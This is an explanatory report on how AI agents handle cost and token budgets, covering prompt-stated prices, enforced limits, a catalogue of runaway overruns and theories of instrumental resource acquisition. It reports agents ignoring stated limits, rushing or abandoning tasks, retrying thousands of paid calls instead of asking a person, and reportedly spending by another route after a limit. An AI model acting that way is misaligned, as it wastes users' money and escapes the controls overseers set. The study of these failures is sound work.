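The agents solved more tasks with price information mainly because they stayed within budget more often. Of the tasks that GPT-5 nano finished within budget, it solved 73% without price information and 55% with it. Without the prices, it tended to stay within budget only on easy tasks, so the lower rate with them doesn't mean that they made its work worse.

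### Planning for calls that might fail

Liu, Tian and colleagues also built a planner, INTENT, that approves or refuses each paid call before the agent makes it. First the harness simulates the rest of the run on the assumption that every call gives the agent what it wants, which produces a list of the calls that the agent is planning to make. Then it adjusts the price of each call for the chance of failure. If a call costs $c_k$ and has a probability $\rho_k$ of working, and the agent will retry until it does, the expected cost is $c_k/\rho_k$. The harness approves the next call if the agent can afford it and

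$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $\gamma$ controls how cautious the harness is.

Suppose an agent has 30 units left and plans two calls. The first uses 10 units and has a 50% chance of working, and the second uses 15 and has a 75% chance. Together they use 25 units, but dividing each call's units by its chance of working gives an expected total of 20 + 20 = 40. With $\gamma = 1$, the harness blocks the first call and shows the agent the plan and its chances of working, so the agent can look for a plan that uses less.

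In this calculation, doubt about whether a tool will work reduces resource use, because it raises the expected amount of resources needed for the tool to succeed. The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. It will overestimate the resources needed if the agent learns from its failures, and underestimate them if the tool can never supply what the agent needs.

With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks at an average cost of 24.9 units, and GPT-5 nano solved 76.0% at 29.2 units. Neither ever went over budget, because the harness blocked any call that would have exceeded it. Three older methods that also prevented overspending solved only 45% to 53% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, so blocking alone doesn't explain the improvement.

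The planner saved money on tools by using more tokens, about three times as many as the prompt with prices for both models. That is worthwhile when a tool call costs dollars, as access to financial data might. For a coding agent, whose file reads and test runs cost little besides tokens, a planner like this could easily increase the bill.

BATS, one of the older methods, did the best of the three with GPT-4.1 mini and the worst with GPT-5 nano. With GPT-5 nano it solved 52.8% of the tasks, only slightly more than the prompt with prices, and used over seven times as many tokens. A competitor ran this test, and BATS was designed for web search, so the result is better evidence of how well the method transfers than of how well it works on the questions it was built for.

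### Agents overspend a budget shared across many questions

Stating prices worked less well when the budget had to cover hundreds of questions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 names, one after another, and gave them $10,000 to spend on searches. The researchers varied the price of a search. At $25 per search, a model could look up 400 of the names, at $50 it could look up 200, and at $2,000 only five.

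The explicit version of the prompt stated the price, the total budget, the number of names already done, how many searches had been made and how many remained. The implicit version left out the number of searches remaining, so the model had to calculate it. For example, after 120 searches at $50 each, a model with a $10,000 budget had $4,000 left, enough for 80 more.

With the explicit prompt, most models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically exceeded the limit. Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B often did so even at prices above $50, when they could afford fewer than 200 searches. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B responded only weakly to the price. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B.

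The models made these extra searches after the prompt showed that none were left. The prompt kept the remaining number up to date and the harness didn't block calls past the limit, so the overruns weren't mistakes in arithmetic.

The two models that kept closest to the limit may not have been better at budgeting. When search was free, GPT-OSS-120B looked up only 30% of the names, or about 150, so a limit of 200 would not require it to search less. Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B normally looked up more than 90%, so the same limit would require them to cut their searches by more than half.

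None of the models kept their searches under control with the implicit prompt, which differed from the explicit prompt only in omitting the number. Any of these models could probably calculate the number if asked, but they evidently either didn't calculate it before deciding to search or didn't act on the result.

The models also made poor choices about which names to look up. Wu and colleagues compared each model's searches with a ranking of all 500 names by how much looking up each one improved the description. Under the tightest limits, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B sometimes made the most valuable search, but agreement with the ranking fell sharply as the limit rose.

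Part of this failure was unavoidable, because a model that sees the names one at a time can't know whether a more valuable search will come later. But the budget information also seems to have done some harm. Most models gained slightly more from searching when the prompt didn't mention cost, and for Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B the difference was much larger.

The harness can choose which names to search for instead of leaving that to the model. Wu and colleagues ranked the names with their classifier, which predicts from a model's internal state whether the model needs help, and used the ranking to allocate the searches. With enough searches for 40% of the names, this raised the six open models' average score by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-OSS-120B's score did not improve. The classifier had the advantage of ranking all the names in advance.

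Two differences may explain why prices reduced spending so much more on StableToolBench. The budget there covered a single task of a few calls, so the agent could see its spending add up within one conversation. Overspending also made the task a failure, whereas Wu and colleagues didn't state the consequences in their prompt. The experiments also used different models, so neither explanation is certain.

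### A price is more useful with a probability

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding and colleagues also examined how Qwen3-8B responds to changes in the price of looking up a fact. When the prompt stated only the price, the model adjusted its behavior only slightly. It sometimes mentioned the price in its reasoning, but it usually answered if it could generate a plausible answer and searched otherwise.

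Once the prompt also contained estimates of how likely the model was to be right with and without a look-up, the model looked up facts much more often when the cost of searching was low and less often when it was high. This improved its choice of when to search, but slightly increased the share of questions for which it looked something up, from 61.4% to 65.3%.

A second task shows how fixed an agent's routine can be. The agent had to load a data file without knowing three details of its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test one detail at a time, or write the loading code immediately and see whether it ran. Each action reduced the final reward by a stated fraction.

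The researchers varied how much running code reduced the agent's reward relative to running a test. When a test reduced the reward by 20%, running the code reduced it by between 11% and 59%. At 11%, trying the code first can be worth the risk, especially when the file's name suggests the format. At 59%, the agent should test more before running the code.

The untrained model always tested first, whatever the prices, and so did a version that Ding and colleagues had trained with the costs included in the reward. Training reduced the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, but the agent had learned a single routine that worked reasonably well on average instead of learning to respond to the price.

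When the prompt included the probability of each format, estimated by a small separate model from the file's name, the agent did change its approach as the prices changed. The average reward rose modestly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it. The probabilities were rough, since the value rated most likely for each detail was right only about two times in three.

### Agents can ration a budget in a game but not in their work

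An agent may know how to save part of a budget for later and still fail to do it. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents a stream of 60 math problems of eight types and let them write at most three reusable scripts. Once an agent had a script for a type, every later problem of that type earned a point automatically. Every turn showed the agent how many more scripts it could write.

Three of the eight problem types were common, appearing about 17 times each on average, while the other five appeared about twice each. The agent didn't know which types were common. Its best strategy was to skip the first problem of each type and write a script when the type came up again. Skipping a problem lost one point, but writing a script for a rare type could lose around 15, because it took the place of a script for a common one.

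Wang and Xu presented the same streams in four ways. In the first, coloured balls replaced the problems, and the agent chose which colours to keep. In the second, it saw the real problems but only had to declare which types it wanted. In the third, it had to write code to claim a type, though it earned the points even if the code was wrong. In the fourth, it had to write scripts that worked. The table gives the share of the budget that each model spent on types it was seeing for the first time.

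| Model | Coloured balls | Declaring a type | Writing code that nobody checks | Writing working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when the task was a game. When they had to write working scripts, they almost always spent the budget on the first types they saw. The budget, the display and the best strategy were the same in both cases, so these models can evidently ration a budget but don't do so when they write tools.

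Their written reasoning is consistent with this. In the game, Opus 4.8 wrote that it was too early to commit and that it was still gathering information. When writing scripts, it started on the problem immediately and mentioned the budget only when little of it was left.

Passing also affects the task differently in the two settings, because an agent that declines to write a script usually leaves a maths problem unsolved. Most training rewards models for solving the problem they are given. Wang and Xu conjecture that training after the initial phase is the cause.

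Training on the game isn't enough to fix the problem. After reinforcement learning with the coloured balls, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, used only 6% of its budget on first sight, down from 74%. It held back just as much when the balls became coins or arrows, but it didn't improve at all when it had to write scripts.

Stating a price for each script didn't help either. In another version of the test, the models changed their choices in the game as the price changed, but not when they had to write code.

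The benchmark makes spending early look more harmful than it is, because Wang and Xu selected streams in which a rare type appears among the first three problems. The difference between the game and the scripts doesn't depend on this selection, since both used the same streams. A version that limited the number of subagents instead of scripts would show whether parent agents have the same weakness.

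### Countdowns and rushed work

Anthropic's *Task budgets* page describes a test feature that lets developers set a token budget for a whole run on several Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model sees how many tokens remain as it works, and should use this to set priorities and finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising its findings before the tokens run out.

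The budget is advisory. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its documentation that the setting doesn't enforce a hard cap. Anthropic nevertheless recommends it to developers who need to enforce a cost ceiling for each task, though a countdown can't enforce one by itself. To enforce the ceiling, Anthropic offers a separate spending limit that pauses the session. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains this limit with the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

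A model may also do worse work when it estimates that it has few tokens left. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, had seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached the end of its context window, the most text it can process at once, it began to summarise its work and make decisions faster. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

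Cognition stopped the shortcuts by changing only how much context the model believed it had. It switched on a context window of a million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000. Since the usable space stayed the same, this is good evidence that the belief caused the behaviour. However, Cognition gives no figures, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much it had left, whereas the agents in BAGEN underestimated how much they still needed. An accurate countdown can correct only the first kind of mistake. If an agent has 50,000 tokens left and wrongly thinks the repair will take 20,000, the countdown gives it no reason to stop.

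Cognition's fix can also lead the harness to interrupt an agent halfway through an edit, because an agent with an apparent budget of a million tokens won't prepare to finish at 200,000. The coding results with Budget Tracker suggest that such interruptions can be damaging. A developer could instead state a budget slightly below the enforced limit, so that the agent can judge when to finish and has room to do it.

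### Which forms restrain spending?

Prices were the only form of budget information that clearly reduced spending in these experiments, and they did so when the budget covered one short task and the prompt tracked what the agent had spent. Even then, between an eighth and a third of the tasks went over budget. Over hundreds of questions, prices made most models search less but didn't keep them within the limit.

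A running count mostly improves how an agent uses its budget. It helps most when the limit is tight enough to interrupt many runs, but it can increase resource use when the limit is generous, because it shows the agent that resources remain. A developer who wants a lower bill should therefore lower the limit and add the count to protect the quality of the work. Advice for each budget level probably has a similar effect, but the Budget Tracker results don't show how much it adds to the count's effect.

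Stating the budget once, as a number, is probably the least effective way to tell an agent about it. None of these experiments tested this alone, but Wu and colleagues' implicit prompt came close. The models ignored that prompt, even though it required less bookkeeping than a single number would. They also largely ignored a visible budget while writing scripts, so showing the number isn't always enough.

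## Do limits enforced by software hold?

Enforced limits stop agents, though often slightly late. Many harnesses count the cost of a response only after it arrives, so the response that crosses the limit still goes through. Much larger overruns happen when each subagent has its own limit, or when nobody has set one. Unlike a stated budget, an enforced limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can end a run just before the agent would have succeeded.

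### What software can limit

| Limit | Who applies it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The harness | The loop stops, often with an error |
| Tokens | The provider for one response, the harness for a whole run | The response breaks off, or the run stops |
| Money | The harness, the provider or a payment service between them | The next call fails, or the run pauses or stops |
| Time | The harness | The run stops |
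| Number of subagents | The harness | The parent can't start another |
| Depth of nesting | The harness | Subagents at the lowest level can't start their own |

Some harnesses combine several of these limits. Docker's *Budget* page describes caps on the money, tokens and working time a run can use, which all of the run's agents share. A run that crosses a cap stops with a message naming it. By default, a run has no caps.

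A turn limit is easy to enforce but is a poor guide to cost, because each later turn processes a longer history. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured spending when developers rely on a turn limit to control it. With one Claude model, spending reached almost 14 times the intended cap of about half a cent.

Providers can cap spending on a customer's whole account, and the customer's own software can't bypass that cap. But Khan points out that such caps can't set a separate budget for each agent in a session, or count what the customer spends with another provider. According to one user's unconfirmed report, an agent that had reached a usage limit kept spending by another route.

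Codex has one setting for how many subagents can run at once and another for how deeply they can nest, according to Vaughan. A cap on simultaneous subagents doesn't limit the total number started, since new ones can replace those that finish. Depth matters most in a harness that caps only how many subagents each agent may start. If each agent may start 6, one level allows 6 subagents in total, two levels allow 42 and three allow 258.

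These caps can be very high. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. If each copy took 20 turns, added 2,000 tokens per turn and reprocessed all its earlier tokens each time, together they would process 420 million tokens.

### A catalogue of overruns

Khan collected 63 incidents in which users of agent software reported spending more than they intended. To find them, Khan took popular GitHub projects for building agents, kept those with a budget setting or an issue about runaway spending, and searched their public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search found 167 candidates in 21 projects. Khan kept 110 of these candidates, which were the 63 incidents and 47 other entries, most of which record missing budget features or requests for them.

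Khan grouped all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software hides or miscounts | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

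The counts are approximate. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Many incidents fit more than one group. For example, a retry loop may also make the context grow.

Only about a tenth of the catalogue's entries are mainly about delegation, so an agent doesn't need subagents to overspend. Most of the losses were small compared with the runaway cases in the news, and the largest was about $2,150.

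Khan stresses that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. It includes projects partly because their users had complained about spending, and it doesn't count the runs that went well, so the total number of runs behind the 63 incidents is unknown. Entries per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents was also growing.

Khan also checked 20 popular projects without first filtering for complaints about cost, and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, so the problem is less likely to be confined to a few badly built projects. This check counted projects with at least one report, so it doesn't show what share of runs overspend.

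### Errors, faults and endless goals

An accounting agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour, according to a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. The report is evidently Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec's trade-press article *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers the report, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives a detailed third-hand account of the case.

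A global financial company used an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. It made more than 15,000 paid calls and disrupted live transactions.

That is about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. An agent that waited for each result would rarely go that fast, so some of the calls probably ran in parallel. A $100 cap, checked before every call, would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, or within ten seconds, while a billing alert the next morning would have come after the money was spent.

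The agent evidently couldn't resolve the error, but the account doesn't show whether it was unsure. It may have been confident that each new attempt would work, like the agents that predicted success in runs that were already failing.

Other runaway bills come from faults in the harness, which waste tokens no matter how sure the agent is of its answer. Khan cites a Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days because a fault made the harness repeatedly compact its history. Anthropic fixed it within two days of the report, but Khan found at least ten similar reports from the following months. In another project, a program that monitored the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

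A goal can also be too broad to finish. If a developer asks an agent to make sure no invoice can ever show a wrong date, there is always another case to test. An agent that keeps testing is following its instructions, even though the developer would probably have been satisfied much earlier.

A spending cap limits the damage in all of these cases, but it doesn't fix the causes. The accounting agent should have handed the record to a person, the compaction fault had to be fixed in the software, and the broad goal needs a definition of "finished".

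### When every subagent has its own limit

A limit on each agent doesn't necessarily limit the whole run. Suppose the agent with the invoice bug has a limit of 100,000 tokens and starts three subagents, and the harness gives each one the same limit. All four agents can stay within their limits while the run uses 400,000 tokens. If each subagent can start three more with the same limit, the run can grow to 13 agents and use up to 1.3 million tokens. Vaughan (2026) calls this kind of failure a delegation leak.

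The harness could instead divide the 100,000 tokens into four shares of 25,000. This would keep the total within the limit, but an agent that needed 30,000 would have to stop even if the others had plenty left. A shared ledger avoids this problem. The harness adds every agent's use to one running total, so the limit stays at 100,000 however many agents there are.

Even a shared ledger can fail if several agents check it at the same moment. Khan tested this with three subagents that each made one call costing 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). In the simplest version, all three checked the 60-unit budget before any of them had recorded a cost. Each found enough money left, so all three made their calls, spending 69 units in total.

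To prevent this, the harness can reserve money before each call. If $r$ is the most that the next call could cost and $B$ is the budget, the harness makes the call only if

$$\text{spent} + \text{reserved} + r \le B$$

After the call, it records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. The total can't exceed $B$ as long as no call costs more than its reservation. Khan's harness reserved 31 units per call in this test:

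| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, charged after each call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared total, with reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal shares, with reservations | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, with reservations | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Reservations kept usage within the budget but blocked useful work. Two calls would have used 46 units, but the harness allowed only one because two reservations came to 62. When each agent got an equal share of 20 units, none could make a call. Khan repeated each version 30 times with the model's randomness turned off, so the trials show how the mechanism works rather than how often it fails in practice.

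Charging after each call also leads to overruns with only one agent. Khan tested five existing set-ups on a task that kept failing, with a two-cent cap. Three relied on turn limits and two tracked the cost after each call, and all five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's tool, which reserves budget in advance, stayed within its caps in this test and in 160 more varied runs. A four-line counter that used the same cost estimates worked just as well for a single agent.

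These overruns look worse than they would in normal use because the caps are so small. One extra call is a large part of a two-cent budget but a trivial part of a $50 one. Someone who runs one agent with a generous limit can usually accept the agent stopping one call late.

Reservations can also fail if the estimates are wrong. Khan's guarantee doesn't cover models that do hidden reasoning, because providers may charge for reasoning tokens beyond the output limit the harness sets. The guarantee also depends on the provider reporting usage honestly and completely. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the real cost, two thirds of sessions exceeded their budget.

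### How Codex shares one limit

In June 2026, OpenAI added a token limit to Codex that covers a whole session. *Add rollout token budget configuration* (rka-oai, 2026), the code change that defines the setting, gives a limit of 100,000 tokens as an example. *Rollout budget implementation* (rka-oai, 2026), a second change, keeps one total for the parent agent and all its subagents. Each time the model completes a response, Codex adds its tokens to that total. With the example limit, the four agents in the invoice example would share 100,000 tokens instead of getting 100,000 each.

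Codex also reminds each agent how much of the shared budget is left, so the limit is both stated and enforced. But as of September, Codex had no command that showed users the remaining balance, according to *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026).

When a response uses up the budget, Codex ends that agent's turn but doesn't interrupt the others. *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026) describes this as an intentional "soft boundary". Each of the other agents can finish its current response, and Codex stops it when it records the tokens for that response. If $n$ agents are active and no response adds more than $r$ tokens to the ledger, then

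$$\text{total use} < B + nr$$

Suppose the ledger shows 99,000 tokens when the parent and its three subagents are each writing a 2,000-token response. The first response to finish brings the total to 101,000 and exhausts the budget. The other three still finish, and the session ends at 107,000.

The possible overshoot grows with the number of active agents. With seven agents and responses of this size, it is under 14,000 tokens. With a thousand agents, it could approach two million tokens, or 20 times the limit. Capping the number of simultaneous subagents therefore also reduces how far they can exceed a shared token limit.

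Codex could reduce the overshoot by cancelling every response as soon as the budget ran out, but the ledger might then undercount usage. Khan notes that when a harness cancels a response partway through, the provider's final usage report may never arrive.

This kind of token limit also limits spending only roughly. The ledger counts output and new input but not input read from the cache, which made up most of the input cost of the 40-turn run on GPT-6 Astra. The settings can also give input less weight than output. In OpenAI's example, a new input token counts as a tenth of an output token, so a session could read up to a million new tokens under a limit of 100,000.

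If the user undoes a turn, its tokens still count toward the limit, because the model has already done the work. But an automated reviewer warned OpenAI that resuming an old session would restart the count at zero, even though Codex restored the session's earlier usage records. If OpenAI left this unchanged, a user who resumed a session five times could use up to six times the limit.

### What a hard limit costs

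Khan's tests also show how much work a strict limit can block. In one, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The harness allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents, and refused the other 18. All 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so even with perfect accounting the cap would have covered only about 27 tasks and about 13 would have been refused. The other five or so refusals happened because the harness reserved 5.6 times as much as the calls cost.

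Counting each prompt's tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the real cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. That delay is small for an agent that runs for an hour, but would be more noticeable in a customer-service chat.

Stopping a run midway wastes more than refusing to start it, because the user has already paid for most of the work. Nearly all the runs that Smékal cut off with a turn limit succeeded when allowed twice as many turns. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their coding agents solved many more tasks when allowed ten extra tool calls.

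Suppose the agent with the invoice bug reaches its limit after spending $3, and another 50 cents would give it a 60% chance of making a repair worth $20. Continuing would gain $11.50 on average, not counting the $3, which is already spent. If the chance were only 2%, continuing would lose 10 cents on average. The agent has spent $3 in both cases, so a limit based only on spending stops it whether it has almost finished or is stuck.

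The harness can preserve more of the work by pausing at the limit, as Anthropic's spending limit does. A developer can then read the agent's progress and decide whether to pay for more. Some harnesses instead end the run with an error. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent-building toolkit on what it offers after an agent runs out of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

A run can lose work that its subagents have already finished. Vaughan writes that when Codex's shared budget runs out, the parent has to combine whatever results are ready. Under OpenAI's code change, however, the parent has at most one response left to do this. If the subagents use the last of the budget while the parent is still waiting, the user may pay for the subagents' reports and get no answer. A harness could prevent this by reserving enough tokens for the parent's final response.

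Subagents that share a budget may also use it unevenly. In another of Khan's tests, four subagents drew on one five-cent budget and made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, only because some sent their requests sooner than others. A developer who needs all four parts of the work could keep the shared ledger but reserve a minimum share for each subagent.

A limit well above the typical cost of a task will rarely interrupt a normal run. If costs follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Smékal found between repeated runs (a factor of 1.34), a limit at 1.5 times the typical cost would stop about one run in 12, and a limit at twice the typical cost would stop about one in 110.

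One limit for every task works much less well because typical costs vary widely, from $0.11 to $1.16 across Smékal's five tasks. A limit of $2.32 is twice the typical cost of the most expensive task but 21 times that of the cheapest, so an agent stuck on the cheapest task could waste over $2 before the harness stopped it. Developers can set a tighter limit for a new kind of task by making a trial run and allowing two or three times its cost.

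## Is this the resource acquisition that AI risk theorists predicted?

The evidence so far suggests that it mostly isn't. Theorists predicted that capable agents with almost any goal would gather resources because resources would help them achieve it. Coding and search agents mostly use resources they have already been given, often on steps that don't help. But in one version of the prediction, an agent gathers resources because it doubts that its task is finished, which closely resembles the behavior of an agent that won't stop checking its work. In a few experiments, agents have also taken resources that nobody gave them.

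### Useful for almost any goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems would have certain drives, including to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps against them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same things because those things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, an agent that calculates digits of pi and an agent that designs paperclips could both benefit from more computers.

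Bostrom's thesis is about what an agent has reason to do, so a habit of using many tokens for no reason isn't an example of it. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's list of drives also includes using resources efficiently, so waste is a poor match for the prediction.

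The thesis allows that more resources aren't always worth acquiring. Bostrom writes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that the gain doesn't justify the effort. He expects a superintelligence to escape this limit because, once it can build a space probe that copies itself, it needs to build only one successful probe and the copies can collect the rest of the resources.

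Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version for simplified worlds. The agent moves between a finite number of states, sees which state it is in, and follows the best possible policy for its reward. The "power" of a state $s$ measures how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

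Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for already being in $s$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and only the long run matters. Then a state from which the agent can reach $n$ permanent outcomes has power $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten.

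Their main theorem is about where such agents end up. For example, an agent might face a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other to a choice between two lasting outcomes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is on the second path. The theorem generalises this count. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

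The theorem requires the agent to maximise its average reward over unlimited time, so the tokens and waiting time used in a one-hour coding run would not count. Counting rearrangements of rewards also treats them all as equally likely, although developers choose rewards deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They don't prove that optimal agents accumulate resources, but conjecture it for agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present.

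Using up a budget can even be the opposite of seeking power in this sense. An agent with 20 tool calls left can do everything that an agent with five left can do, and more. So an agent that wanted to keep its options open would save its calls unless the information it got from using them was worth more. Wang and Xu's agents used nearly all their script slots on the first types of problem they saw, which left them few slots for later problems.

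### Thirty-two paperclips and a free check

Bostrom describes the version that starts from doubt in a footnote to his paper. An agent has the goal of making 32 paperclips, and it makes them. It could then use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and repeat the tests to be more certain. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, unless some other action had a higher expected value. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the argument with a million paperclips. In the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, the agent makes only ten, and becoming more certain that it has made them is still always worth more to it than stopping.

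Suppose success is worth 1, the agent starts with a 10% chance of having made a mistake, and each check (with any repair it leads to) halves that chance. The gain from check number $k$ is

$$\frac{0.1}{2^k}$$

The gain is 0.05 for the first check, 0.025 for the second, 0.0125 for the third and 0.00625 for the fourth. It never reaches zero, so the agent never stops if there is no penalty for checking. If each check carries a penalty of 0.01, the stopping rule from decision theory ends the run after three, because the penalty for the fourth would exceed its gain.

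| Cost of a check | Checks worth making | Remaining chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.25% |
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.16% |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 0.00015% |
| 0 | No limit | Falls towards zero |

Reducing the penalty for each check by a factor of 10,000 only raises the number of checks the agent makes from three to 16. The number is larger if the chance of a mistake falls more slowly. If that chance is $0.1/(n+1)$ after $n$ checks, then at the smallest positive penalty in the table, the agent makes 315 checks for 32 paperclips before it stops.

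Bostrom writes that the agent could keep checking without limit if doing so had no relevant downside for it, and the argument depends on that condition. A second order of paperclips would be enough to stop the agent, since every further check of the first order would delay the second.

When a real agent runs a check, it always takes some of the user's time or money, but checks may have carried no penalty during training. Many training methods reward a correct answer regardless of the effort used to reach it, which is close to Bostrom's condition. This similarity is the best reason to take the comparison seriously.

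Agents sometimes continue after they have succeeded. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), 4 of 24 runs continued to the token cap although the agent had already saved a model that passed the tests. This happened in none of the 16 runs in which the agent received a notice about its budget. If the notice had no effect, all four such runs would still fall in the first group about one time in nine, so the difference is weak evidence that the notice helped. The counts don't show whether the agents were checking their work, trying to improve it, or unaware that it was good enough.

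Bostrom's agent also differs from many real ones in that each of its tests removes some of the remaining doubt. Weinberger and Hozez's coding agent reran a passing set of tests six times and learned nothing from the repeats. A rational agent would have had no reason to rerun them, even if doing so used no resources. Bostrom's argument implies that an agent would instead keep inventing better tests.

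### Would most agents bother?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that resources would be useful to have and the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. The literature often treats the two claims as one. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes instrumental convergence as the idea that many agents will find power useful and "hence" pursue it.

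To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires and calculates which options it will prefer. In any one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is true even if one option is "acquire resources", because the agent may happen to dislike whatever acquiring them involves.

Gallow finds three biases. The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices. To illustrate the third, suppose the agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and each day it can take that prize or wait for the next. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it should wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

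A bias towards having more choices need not lead an agent to acquire resources, or even to stay alive. Gallow describes a game in which an agent can either leave safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing can lead to many more choices than leaving, so an agent with random desires is biased towards playing.

One reply is that one-off decisions leave out the later use that makes resources valuable. An agent with $100 can buy anything an agent with $10 can, and much more. When decisions come in sequence, Gallow's third bias agrees in direction with Turner and colleagues' theorem. Neither result settles the remaining dispute, which is over how often gathering resources opens up enough new choices to be worthwhile.

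Gallow also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk. But by Bostrom's argument from doubt, the agent might start checking that it really delivered the milk after the delivery, when checking can no longer delay it. A deadline would help more, because if the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does in the eleventh minute can change whether it succeeded.

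A coding agent has a known task, so there is no need to assume that its desires are random. The question is whether more tokens would help with that task by more than they cost.

### Agents that settle for enough

If maximising is the problem, a designer could build an agent that accepts any result that is good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. An agent that needs to be 99% sure of its 32 paperclips can stop after four checks, even if it would lose nothing by checking more. But it doesn't have to stop there, because a plan with a million checks also meets the 99% requirement, and satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses.

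*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking results to agents of this kind. In the fork example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six different orders. Averaged over those orders, an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 chooses one of the two outcomes on the second path two thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser does. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also takes the second path in four of the six orders. The tendency in this example arises because the second path has more outcomes, and it has little to do with how ambitious the agent is.

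A designer can fix the satisficer by telling it to choose the good-enough plan that uses the fewest resources. This works by adding the penalty for resource use that the satisficer lacked.

Jessica Taylor proposed another design in 2016, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the ways human programmers fix bugs, and ranks them by expected value. Then it picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q$ at 10%, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If one ordinary repair in 100,000 involves buying a server, at most one quantilized repair in 10,000 will. A maximiser would buy the server every time if that had the highest expected value.

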